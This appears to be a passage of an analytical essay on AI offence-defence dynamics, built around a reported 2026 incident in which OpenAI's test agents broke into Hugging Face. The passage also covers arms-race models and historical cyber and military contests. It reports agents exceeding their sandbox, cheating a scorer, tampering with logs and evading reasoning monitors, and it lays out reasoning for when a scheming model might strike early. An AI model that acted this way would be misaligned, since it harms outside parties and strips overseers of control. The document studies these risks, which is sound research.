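| 9 July | First recorded action against Hugging Face | Attack |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's working systems | Attack |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | Containment |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose AI it was | Disclosure |
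| 19 July | An alarm alerts OpenAI to agents in its own network | Detection |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases and begins containing the agents | Attribution |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related versions | Containment |

Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack on their company about two days after the agents got in. The agents had taken less than 13 hours to go from controlling one program to administering several groups of machines. The staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The company later changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

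Attribution took another week. The two companies realised they were chasing the same intruder only after OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and compared findings with Hugging Face. Meanwhile, other agents kept attacking OpenAI's network. On 19 July, a different unreleased model used keys that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Removing System A may therefore not be enough if what it leaves behind can help the next system get in.

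Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorting the company's security alarms helped to reveal a break-in. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the intruder had touched and which actions were decoys, which took hours instead of days. Commercial frontier models refused the work because the log was full of real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers.

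In this case the attackers had the stronger AI, the reverse of the usual argument. They had a frontier laboratory's unreleased model, while the defenders analysed the attack with an open-weight model that was months behind in hacking tests. The weaker model was still useful, because reading a log is easier than breaking into a company. But it was people who revoked the credentials, and most of the AI analysis explained the damage after it had happened.

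Better use of AI at OpenAI might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation. Staff had also received an alarm two weeks before the breach and decided not to stop the test. No monitor alone could have shortened that decision. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

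### Why "hostile" fits only partly

The agents' actions worked against the people defending Hugging Face, so they count as hostile in the sense used here. But their aim was to succeed on ExploitGym, a test OpenAI was using in which agents must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible.

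Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the episode for METR, and describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the answer, so the extra work gained them nothing.

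About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Others declined, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the other agents were clearly hacking infrastructure and that it shouldn't take part. Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated to attack an outside company but went ahead after another posted "GO". Nothing in these accounts suggests a lasting plan against Hugging Face or people in general.

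The victim has less reason to care about the attacker's aim. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI with computer crime, and compares the case with the Morris Worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. He adds that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The damage was fairly small, at least for customers. The agents opened five customer datasets, which appeared to relate to the tests, read some technical records, and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

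The biggest difference from an escaped System A is that the models ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop the tests, lock away the weights and end the attack. If the agents had copied the weights elsewhere, OpenAI could not have shut those copies down, even with the same staff and alarms.

### Harm that a better defender can't undo

A defence that arrives late can still limit a steady theft of medical records. Delay does more harm in a disease outbreak, because each day's infections cause more infections.

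Suppose an attacker infects 100 people with an engineered virus, and the number of infections doubles every $D$ days. After $t$ days, the total is roughly

$$I(t) = 100 \times 2^{t/D}.$$

If $D$ is 5, about 410,000 people are infected after 60 days and about 105 million after 100. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, but the formula shows how quickly time to respond runs out.

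Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence came out. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two of those days. Most of the rest went on trials and manufacturing. AI may speed up parts of that too, but volunteers' bodies still need weeks to respond to a dose, and factories have to make billions of doses.

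Harm grows so fast here that saving even 12.6 days, as the faster AI did in the software example, would cut infections by a factor of about 5.7 ($2^{12.6/5}$). Slowing the spread helps more. If cleaner air and quick tests stretched the doubling time from 5 days to 20, the total after 100 days would be 3,200 instead of 105 million. This supports Buterin's preference for protections that are already in place when the attack begins, and Byrnes's doubt that a good AI that starts work afterwards could catch up.

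*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that layered defences fail if an attacker needs to win in only one area. Defenders could stop every hacking campaign in time and still lose everything to one pathogen. A newer AI would then have to provide defences in time in biology, cybersecurity and physical security alike.

Defenders can also prepare to reverse some harms. If the clinic keeps a backup disconnected from its network and an AI deletes its records, the clinic loses a few days of work instead of its whole history. No similar preparation can reverse the theft of letters or the death of patients, so the timing premise matters most in those cases.

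### Why a model might strike early

If Toby Ord is right that a model due for replacement has reason to strike early, rapid progress can bring attacks sooner. For example, a model with aims of its own might have a 2% chance of taking power now and a 40% chance in two years if it kept growing stronger. If it expected to stay in use, it would wait. If its developer will replace it in three months, its own later chance is zero, so it has reason to act now despite the low odds.

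Replacement doesn't always end a model's influence. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord warns that a scheming model which helps to design its successor could pass on its objectives. Let $p$ be its chance of success now, $q$ the chance that the successor inherits its aims, and $P$ the successor's chance of success. If a failed attempt ends everything, the model does better by striking now only when

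$$p > qP.$$

With $p$ at 2% and $P$ at 40%, a hidden model should wait if $q$ is above 5%. Developers therefore need to stop models from influencing their successors, but doing so removes a hidden model's reason to wait. Developers who succeed should expect earlier attempts and guard against them.

This reasoning assumes that the model calculates well. Barten and his co-author suggest that an AI might also act early because it is overconfident or has a narrower aim than taking over the world. OpenAI's agents fit the narrow aim much better than they fit Ord's case, since they were trying to pass a test, not to avoid replacement. There is still no clear case of a model attacking people because it expected a successor.

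### Whether early attempts serve as warnings

Optimists reply that early attempts are weak and that people learn from each failure to prepare. In the example, replacement lowers the model's chance of success from 40% to 2%. If ten successive models each made an independent attempt at 2%, the chance that at least one succeeded would be $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$, less than half the 40% chance of a single model that waited. The chance would be lower still if people learned from each failure.

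High running costs may also limit the threat from the first dangerous models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord explains that developers increasingly improve their models by having them do more computing on each task, which makes each task more expensive. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that there might not be enough computing power to run enough copies of the first superhuman AI for a rebellion. People could then study it before it became cheap to run. But that period might be short. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's September score at about a sixth of the cost per task.

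An attempt works as a warning only if people notice it, survive it and change what they do. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". It delayed its largest planned training run, extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and isolated its tests more strictly. But the company had missed smaller warnings in May and June, and it had to pause training again in September after another agent got past its network restrictions.

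One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. But later attempts could be harder to notice. The agents at OpenAI left tens of thousands of messages on a board that investigators could read, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was already better than its predecessor at evading checks on its reasoning. A failed attempt with a pathogen could also kill a great many people before anyone learned from it.

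## How the contest develops over many generations

The contest can continue for years after System A is removed, as the criminals who ran it return with newer models and the defenders answer with newer ones of their own. Whether the defenders stay safe then depends on how each side responds to the other and on whether every new defensive AI stays loyal.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered weather forecasting, described such a series of responses between two countries. If $x$ and $y$ are the countries' levels of armament, then

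$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

The terms $ky$ and $lx$ represent fear, since each country arms faster the more weapons the other has. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* calls the terms $-ax$ and $-by$ "internal brakes". Weapons cost money and people tire of paying for them, so a country arms more slowly the more weapons it already has. The constants $g$ and $h$ represent grievances, which lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival. They are negative if the countries are friendly.

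Suppose that $a = b = 1$ and $g = h = 1$. If $k = l = 0.9$, both arsenals settle at 10 units, because the rate of change at that level is $0.9 \times 10 - 10 + 1 = 0$. If $k = l = 1.1$, fear outweighs the brakes and both arsenals grow without limit. In general, the race settles if $ab$ is greater than $kl$. The two races look similar at first. If both countries start with nothing, each has 1.8 units of arms after two years in the race that settles and 2.2 in the one that doesn't. After 20 years, the figures are 8.6 and 64.

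In Richardson's equations, countries arm because they fear each other, and a country facing a rival that never changes eventually stops arming. AI developers mostly improve their models to win customers and keep up with competitors, so defenders would keep getting better models even if System A never changed.

The equations also leave out progress that both sides share. A country can't use its rival's warships, but a criminal can download an open-weight model that a hospital also uses. To include this, we can add the same term $p(t)$ to both equations for AI progress that anyone can use. If the two sides have the same brakes and the same fear ($a = b$ and $k = l$), subtracting one equation from the other gives

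$$\frac{d(x-y)}{dt} = -(a+k)(x-y) + g - h.$$

Shared progress makes both sides stronger without changing the gap between them, and a newer AI can beat an older one only if there is a gap.

### When defending makes attacking more worthwhile

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which the defender's own spending can raise the attacker's return. Let $I_a$ and $I_d$ be the attacker's and defender's investment in AI, $q$ the chance of a break-in, and $q_0$ that chance when neither side uses AI. The odds of a break-in are

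$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0} \cdot \frac{f(I_a)}{1 + \delta(I_a)\, I_d\, s}.$$

Here $f$ measures how much AI strengthens the attack, and $s$ measures how much of the activity on its own systems the defender can see. The effectiveness of defensive AI, $\delta$, falls as the attacker invests more, because attackers learn to evade the defender's installed tools.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that $q_0$ is 50%, $s$ is 1, and one unit of attacking AI raises $f$ from 1 to 1.5 and lowers $\delta$ from 2 to 0.5:

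| Units of defensive AI | Chance of a break-in, no attacking AI | Chance with one unit of attacking AI | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 2 | 17% | 43% | 26 points |
| 20 | 2.4% | 12% | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2 points |

With no defensive AI, the attacker has nothing to evade. Two units make evasion valuable, so the attacker has more reason to invest. At 20 units, the defence is strong enough that the attacker gains less from investing. In every row, the defender is better off investing, so this isn't an argument against defensive AI. But a clinic that buys a little of it should expect attackers to adapt.

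Bono then asks whether one more unit of AI helps the attacker more than one more unit helps the defender. Suppose the defender must watch $N$ entry points, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and divides its attention equally among them. Let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be how far a warning at one entry point helps the defender to watch the others. Before either side has invested, the ratio of the two effects is

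$$R_0 = \frac{\alpha N}{\delta_0\, s\, \bigl(1 + \gamma (N-1)\bigr)},$$

where $\alpha$ is how quickly AI starts to strengthen attacks and $\delta_0$ is the initial effectiveness of defensive AI. The defender has the advantage if $R_0$ is below 1. If every warning helps everywhere ($\gamma = 1$), $N$ cancels and the condition is $\delta_0 s > \alpha$. If warnings don't help elsewhere ($\gamma = 0$), the defender needs $\delta_0 s > \alpha N$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, $\delta_0 s = 2$ and ten entry points, $R_0$ is 3 without sharing and 0.3 with full sharing. It falls below 1 once $\gamma$ passes about 0.22.

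This condition applies only at the start of the race. As the defender invests, the attacker gains more from evasion and the ratio rises. If $\delta = 2/(1 + 3I_a)$, which fits the table, the ratio for a single entry point passes 1 when the defender has invested only about 0.2 units. Bono counts units of deployment, not dollars, so a ratio of 1 means an even contest only if a unit costs both sides the same.

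In Bono's model, the race can't escalate without limit, as it can in Richardson's. If returns diminish and the defences don't collapse too quickly, the race settles at the same balance wherever it starts. A defender who invests late ends up in the same position as one who invests early, but suffers more break-ins before then. Reaching the same balance helps little if one of those break-ins does irreversible harm.

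A new generation of AI that doubles both $\alpha$ and $\delta_0$ leaves $R_0$ unchanged. Newer models shift the balance towards defenders only while defenders have them and attackers don't. Sharing warnings doesn't depend on such a lead, but Bono thinks companies will do too little of it, because each bears the cost while the others enjoy much of the benefit. He doesn't derive this economic argument from the model. The NCSC's planned Cyber Shield would share warnings between British organisations.

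### Prevention against a growing attacker

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, let the contest itself change over time. Both work for the US Federal Reserve, and their last chapter, "The Agentic Arms Race", follows an attacker's capability $C$ and a defender's stock of prevention $P$:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = C\,(\mu e^{-\theta P} - \varepsilon), \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = w - \xi C.$$

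The attacker's capability $C$ grows at rate $\mu$ and decays at rate $\varepsilon$. Prevention slows its growth because an attacker with fewer targets has less reason to improve. The defender adds prevention at a constant rate $w$, but the attacker erodes it by finding new ways in, and does so faster as $C$ rises. The parameter $\xi$ sets how much faster, so prevention builds up only while $C$ is below $w/\xi$.

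Their illustrative values are $\mu = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\theta = 1$, $w = 0.3$ and $\xi = 0.5$, which put this threshold at 0.6. Whether the defender wins depends on where both sides start. Solving the equations for the dividing line shows that a defender with no prevention wins only if the attacker's capability starts below about 0.12. With a prevention stock of 1, the limit rises to about 0.39, and with a stock of 3, to about 1.08. Below the line, prevention builds up until the attacker's capability shrinks towards zero. Above it, the attacker's capability grows without limit and the defender's prevention runs out. In this model, an early start can decide who wins, whereas in Bono's model it only reduces losses along the way.

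Nagaraj and Lee describe the two sides as evolving together, but they acknowledge that they don't model growth in the defender's own capability. The defender never gets a newer AI, so $w$ stays at 0.3. This makes the model too pessimistic for defenders who keep upgrading.

It assumes, too optimistically, that attackers stop improving when targets become scarce. A criminal gang might stop, but the AI models it downloads could keep improving because the companies that make them have other customers. If $C$ grew regardless of prevention, it would eventually pass $w/\xi$ from any starting point, and the defender could hold on only by raising $w$ about as fast, which newer defensive AI might do.

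Nagaraj and Lee also compare detecting attacks with removing what attackers could misuse. Detection has to keep pace with the attacker. If it costs $K$ a year now, the attacker's capability grows at rate $g$, and the defender discounts future costs at rate $r$, the total cost in today's money is

$$\frac{K}{r - g}.$$

With $K = 0.5$ and $r = 10\%$, the total is 5 if the attacker never improves and 50 if it improves by 9% a year. Removing a dangerous option costs 2 in their example, however fast the attacker improves. For instance, the clinic could take away its web server's permission to delete backups, and no later AI could use that permission unless it found a way to restore it.

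The formula works only if $g$ is below $r$. If an attacker's capability doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for the length of hacking tasks, $g$ would be about 177% a year, far above any normal discount rate, and the cost of detection would be infinite. But the formula assumes that the price of detection never falls. If it fell at rate $p$, the total would be $K/(r + p - g)$, which stays at 5 if prices fall as fast as attackers improve. AI prices have been falling quickly, so detection may be less hopeless than under the original formula.

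Nagaraj and Lee also point out that detection limits harm that people can repair, while removal prevents harm that they can't. This distinction partly reconciles their view with that of Li and Zhu (2025), who think perfect protection is neither possible nor affordable. In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, they want defenders to keep essential services running and recover quickly. Recovery would help more with the clinic's appointment system than with its stolen letters.

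In Nagaraj and Lee's model, prevention also discourages attackers from investing, whereas in Bono's a little defence encourages them. The results differ because attackers can learn to evade a monitor, but prevention removes the target. Both results are theoretical, and nobody has measured $\delta$ or $\xi$ for real attackers. Nagaraj and Lee warn that their numbers aren't forecasts.

### The Red Queen and Core War

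The Red Queen hypothesis in biology holds that a species must keep evolving just to maintain its position, because its predators, prey and parasites keep evolving too. It is named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. Similarly, Bono's $R_0$ stays the same when $\alpha$ and $\delta_0$ double together, so neither side gains on the other even though both have improved.

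In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the company Sakana AI, created such a race between computer programs. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory of 8,000 cells. The warriors take turns running one instruction at a time, and each tries to be the last one running. A warrior can copy itself, search for an opponent before striking, or scatter instructions that crash any program that runs them.

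Each of the 96 runs started from a different human-written warrior. In every round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote and altered warriors, and the one that did best against earlier champions became that round's champion. Older champions never changed. New warriors trained against only the last champion in some runs and against all earlier champions in others.

The researchers then tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that they hadn't trained against. On average, later champions beat or tied more of these than earlier ones did. In a simpler experiment, the model evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96% of the opponents, but a typical one beat or tied only 28%. Training against a changing series of opponents therefore seems to have produced warriors that do better against unfamiliar ones. Even so, one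 of the strongest warriors that Kumar and colleagues describe lost to about 15% of the human-written ones.

Later champions didn't always beat earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues give no overall win rate against previous champions, but they counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which one champion beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. In any such cycle, at least one earlier champion must beat a later one. Training against all previous champions instead of only the latest cut the number of cycles by 77%. A defender who prepares only for the latest attack may therefore lose to an old one, which is a reason to keep testing new systems against old models and exploits.

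The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini throughout, so it doesn't show whether a newer language model would beat an older one. In early trials, larger models didn't do significantly better. Core War is also more symmetrical than most break-ins, because both programs attack and defend, and neither has to keep other services running, such as a hospital's computer systems.

### The risk that builds up

In all these models, the defender's AI is on the defender's side. Suppose instead that each new generation might turn hostile, and that people rely on the next one to stop it. If each generation independently has a 2% chance of turning hostile, the chance that at least one of ten does is about 18%, by the same arithmetic as for ten early takeover attempts.

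The 2% chance that each generation is hostile is only an illustration. If a new generation arrived every 75 days, the interval between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, ten generations would take about two years. The chance of at least one hostile generation would pass 50% after 35 generations, or about seven years.

Each generation is the most capable when it arrives, so in this simple picture 18% is also the chance that the most capable AI in existence is hostile at some point. A hostile third generation would eventually face a better fourth one, but a hostile tenth would have no successor yet. People would have to catch it with older models and their own judgement, or survive until the eleventh is ready. Adding generations only postpones this problem, because the newest one never has a successor yet.

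The risk over many generations depends heavily on whether the 2% changes:

| Chance that a generation turns hostile | Chance in the tenth | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 2% and halves each time | 0.004% | 4% |
| Stays at 2% | 2% | 18% |
| Starts at 2% and grows by a quarter each time | 15% | 50% |

If the chance keeps halving, the total stays at about 4% no matter how many generations follow. Developers might achieve something like this if they learn from each failure. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour before release, and newer models could help people inspect their successors.

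There are also reasons to expect the chance to rise. Newer models may keep getting better at recognising tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, so hostile models may become harder to notice as they become more dangerous. Developers also hand more of their research to AI each year. Nobody knows which tendency is stronger. The starting 2% can't be estimated from past cases either, because no released model has clearly turned out to have lasting hostile aims.

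The generations probably aren't independent, since one can pass flaws to the next. If all ten would turn hostile together or not at all, the chance of any hostility is 2% instead of 18%, but in that 2% of cases no loyal successor ever comes. With independent generations, the chance that two particular neighbours are both hostile is $0.02^2$, or 1 in 2,500. If a hostile generation has an even chance of corrupting its successor, that rises to about 1 in 100. For people relying on a newer AI to clean up after an older one, the chance that both are hostile matters more than the 18%.

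### Whether several defenders help

Defenders could rely on other systems of similar strength instead of waiting for a successor. In November 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within five points of one another on Artificial Analysis's index. If one turned hostile, the other two could respond immediately.

If three developers each have an independent 2% chance of producing a hostile model in each generation, the chance that all three models in a generation are hostile is $0.02^3$, or 8 in a million. But the chance that at least one is hostile is about 6% per generation, compared with 2% for a single developer, and 45% over ten generations. People would therefore face more hostile systems, but they would almost always have loyal ones to use against them.

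Those loyal systems would have no lead. In the toy inequality $d - a > k$, the left side would be about zero, so they would defend successfully only if $k$ is negative. That might be true where a defender can lock an account or disconnect a server, but probably isn't for an engineered virus. Two loyal systems could also split the work against one hostile system, if the work can be divided.

The bigger doubt is whether the three would fail independently. If half of each model's 2% chance of being hostile comes from a shared cause, such as a common training method that goes wrong, the chance that all three are hostile is about 1%. That is more than a thousand times higher than before, and adding a fourth or fifth developer would barely reduce it. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that if banks all build their monitoring agents on one model, the agents share a blind spot that adding more agents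 doesn't remove. They recommend that regulators encourage banks to use different models.

Using different models may not prevent agents from failing together. Nagaraj and Lee show that this can still happen when agents defer to one another more under stress, and that a compromised agent can persuade others to help it. The agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading "GO" may be an example, though the agents there shared a developer.

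Core War gives a small hint that separate developers may also end up with similar systems. Over successive rounds, champions from independent runs behaved more and more alike, though their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues could detect this only by averaging over many runs, so it is weak evidence about AI companies. But it suggests that a regulator who wants defenders to fail independently should compare how their systems behave under attack, since different code doesn't guarantee different weaknesses.

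## What earlier cyber and military arms races show

The game Core War was inspired by two real programs, Creeper and Reaper, which ran in the early 1970s on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Reaper was perhaps the first program written to find and delete another, and it succeeded completely. Later contests between programs or armed forces have rarely gone so well for the newer side.

### Reaper and Creeper

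Bob Thomas, an engineer at the US company BBN, wrote Creeper to show that a program could move from one computer to another, for instance to an idle machine on the other coast, where it was early morning. On each computer it reached, it printed a message daring people to catch it. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that also copied itself. Because a bug might make such a program copy itself forever, Tomlinson also wrote Reaper, which travelled round the network and shut down any Creeper it found.

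Tomlinson explains in OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* that Creeper could have reached 28 computers at most, so Reaper could visit them all. Their operators had agreed to the experiment. Both programs travelled through software that existed for that purpose, so Reaper didn't have to break in anywhere.

All four premises held. Nobody updated Creeper to help it escape, Reaper did what its author wanted and could reach every hiding place, and Creeper did no damage in the meantime. The victims of a hostile AI are unlikely to have even two of these advantages. When the interviewer asked whether modern Reapers could clear today's networks of viruses, Tomlinson thought for 45 seconds, by his own estimate, and said he didn't think it was practical.

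### Welchia and Blaster

In 2003, someone released a worm called Welchia, without asking permission, that was meant to remove another worm, Blaster, from infected computers. Microsoft had published a patch for a serious flaw in Windows on 16 July. Ten days later, a researcher posted a working exploit, and on 11 August Blaster, which reused that exploit, began to spread. In its first few hours, the number of infected computers doubled about every nine minutes. Welchia appeared on 18 August.

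Naraine (2003), in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, reports that Welchia got in through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster's file, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It searched for new targets by sending short messages to check for other machines, and it sent so many that it swamped company networks. It could also get in through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, so a company that had patched against Blaster could still catch Welchia. A director at the antivirus company Symantec said Welchia was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

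The damage reached the US government. Weaver (2003), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, cited a report that three-quarters of the Navy and Marine Corps network had become unusable, and called it the final nail in the coffin for defensive worms. In September, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants against criminal and terrorist records went down for nine hours. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* cites an internal message that blamed a virus in the system. According to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, a spokeswoman denied that the system was infected and said the department had quarantined the network it ran on.

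Welchia deleted copies of Blaster, but it may not have been needed. Before Welchia existed, Blaster's activity had already started to fall as people patched or disconnected their computers. The decline began within eight hours of the outbreak, and for about four days activity halved roughly every 12 hours. Bransfield, who helped a government organisation deal with an infection, concludes in *The Welchia Worm* (2003) that Welchia caused many more problems than it solved. He points out that it also left a backdoor on the computers it repaired, and says that earlier "good worms" had turned out badly too.

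Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself on 1 January 2004. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30% of the infected machines by then. Network traffic returned to normal after the remaining machines restarted and the worm deleted itself.

The Blaster worm remained active after a fix was available. In August and September 2004, it was still launching attacks from more than 200,000 internet addresses, though one machine may have used several. Almost none of these addresses had been active in the original outbreak, so the worm was apparently infecting new computers as people cleaned the old ones.

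On any single computer, Welchia usually beat Blaster, so the contest premise held in a narrow sense. The allegiance premise failed because the computers' owners hadn't chosen Welchia, couldn't test it and had no way to call it off. Its author may have meant well, but Welchia still took down networks.

Less dramatic measures worked better in the long run. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, a Microsoft employee credits automatic updates and a firewall that a Windows update switched on by default, though Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of Blaster a day. The company also got faster at responding. It says in eWeek's *Sasser* that recovery took 38 days after Blaster but five after Sasser, a similar worm, in 2004.

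### Antivirus software against self-altering viruses

Blaster's copies were all alike, which made them easy to recognise. Other virus authors had been working since the 1980s on viruses whose copies looked different from one another. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how antivirus companies kept up.

Early antivirus programs searched files for a signature, a string of bytes that appeared in every copy of a virus. Virus authors responded by encrypting the body of the virus with a different key in each copy. Only the short decryption routine stayed the same, so antivirus researchers used that as the signature. From 1990, polymorphic viruses generated a new decryption routine for every copy. Some could produce billions of billions of billions of routines, and researchers had to write a special detector for each such virus, which could take months.

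In the mid-1990s, several companies adopted a better method, generic decryption. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can't do any damage. If the program contains a virus, the virus decrypts itself to run, and the scanner searches the simulated memory for its signature. This made the more elaborate disguise a waste of the attacker's time, because researchers could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours, while its author might have spent weeks or months on it.

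Nachenberg already recognized that users won't wait five minutes for each file, so the scanner has to give up at some point, and a virus can try to outlast it by running instructions that do nothing. Attackers soon went further and wrote viruses that have no constant body to find, even in memory. *Hunting For Metamorphic*, by Ször and Ferrie, traces the spread of these viruses to Windows, where a simple one appeared in December 1998 and more complex ones followed in 2000. One of these, Win95/Bistro, could also run millions of pointless steps before doing anything suspicious.

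Defenders had a clear advantage for three to five years, until attackers changed the kind of virus they wrote. The defenders kept some of their gains, since Ször and Ferrie say that most products could still deal with ordinary polymorphic viruses fairly easily. The lag premise failed here because the attackers kept improving.

Ször and Ferrie also explain why a scanner that catches 90% of infected files can still fail. Suppose the user replaces every infected file that the scanner finds with a clean backup, but the virus then infects the clean files again, and each new copy has a 10% chance of escaping detection. After $n$ rounds, the share of files with an infection that the scanner can't see is

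$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

The share of copies the scanner misses is 10% after one round, 65% after ten and 90% after 22. By then the scanner finds very little, so the user may think the computer is nearly clean. A defensive AI that missed one in ten copies of an escaped AI could have the same problem, if the copies it missed went on to replace the ones it deleted.

### WannaCry

Defenders sometimes lose even when they already have what they need to win. On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry worm began locking people's files and demanding payment to release them, and it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It used an exploit from the US National Security Agency that an unknown group had published in April. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, 59 days before the attack.

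The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that every National Health Service organisation in England infected by WannaCry was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Computing's *NHS could have avoided WannaCry simply by patching Windows 7* reports that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had sent critical alerts in March and April, but it couldn't compel hospitals to act on them, and the government had no formal way to check whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had assessed the security of 88 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and none had passed.

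WannaCry locked 34 trusts out of some of their devices and disrupted at least 46 more. Many in the second group had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution, because central advice hadn't reached them in time. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. That evening Marcus Hutchins, the critic of fighting AI with AI, stopped the locking by registering a web address that the worm checked before locking a computer. This worked only because WannaCry's authors had built that check into it.

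The exploit was out of date, Microsoft was on the defenders' side, and the patch worked. The problem was delay, almost all of which came from installing the patch. A properly configured firewall would have protected even the hospitals that hadn't installed the patch.

### HMS Dreadnought

A new system can make older ones obsolete in warfare as well as in computer security. HMS Dreadnought, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, was faster than earlier battleships and had ten heavy guns where they typically had four. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, stockpiled material before the design was final and delayed all other construction to get the ship built quickly. As a result, two battleships of the previous type weren't ready until 1908.

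According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, HMS Dreadnought made all other battleships obsolete. Britain had the most of these older ships, and people have criticised Admiral Fisher ever since for throwing away its lead. But other navies were already planning ships with the same kind of armament, so Britain would probably have lost that lead anyway, and Fisher ensured that it started the new race ahead.

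Britain's head start over Germany, its main rival, lasted almost three years, until Germany's first comparable battleship entered service in October 1909. The Royal Australian Air Force notes that newer battleships soon outclassed Dreadnought. Britain still had the larger modern fleet in 1914 because it had kept building. In 1909 alone, after a public panic about German shipbuilding, the government decided to order eight of the new ships.

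A new generation of weapons can wipe out the advantage its own side built up with the previous one, and the lead then depends on who can build faster. An AI developer might similarly release a model that made its customers' existing defences useless. The customers would be safe only if they could replace those defences before an attacker got a comparable model.

Dreadnought also complicates the idea of a direct contest between new and old. She could have beaten any older battleship in a gun fight, but she never fought one. Her only famous success was ramming a German submarine in 1915, and she missed Jutland, the war's major battleship engagement, because she was being refitted. In October 1914, a single German mine sank HMS Audacious, a more powerful battleship that had been in service for about a year. The weaker side didn't have to fight the kind of battle that the strongest ships were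 designed to win. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, argues that Fisher understood this, that Dreadnought was a technology demonstrator, and that Fisher's real bet was on submarines and armoured cruisers.

### The German radio beams

In 1940, German bombers followed radio beams to find British cities in the dark. In the first system, Knickebein, a transmitter sent out two slightly overlapping beams, one carrying dots and the other dashes. The pilot heard a steady tone along the narrow strip where both were equally strong. The crew dropped their bombs when they reached a second pair of beams, which crossed the first near the target.

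R. V. Jones, a 28-year-old British scientist, worked out what the Germans were doing from prisoners' conversations and captured papers and equipment. On the night of 21 June 1940, an RAF plane found the beams where he had predicted. Each side then improved its equipment in response to the other's:

| German system | What it did better | First used over Britain | British response |
|---|---|---|---|
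| Knickebein | Worked with receivers that bombers already carried | June 1940 | Jamming, at first with adapted hospital equipment, effective by the autumn |
| X-Gerät | Narrower beams and a clock that timed the bomb release | August 1940 | Jamming, effective only after the raid on Coventry in November |
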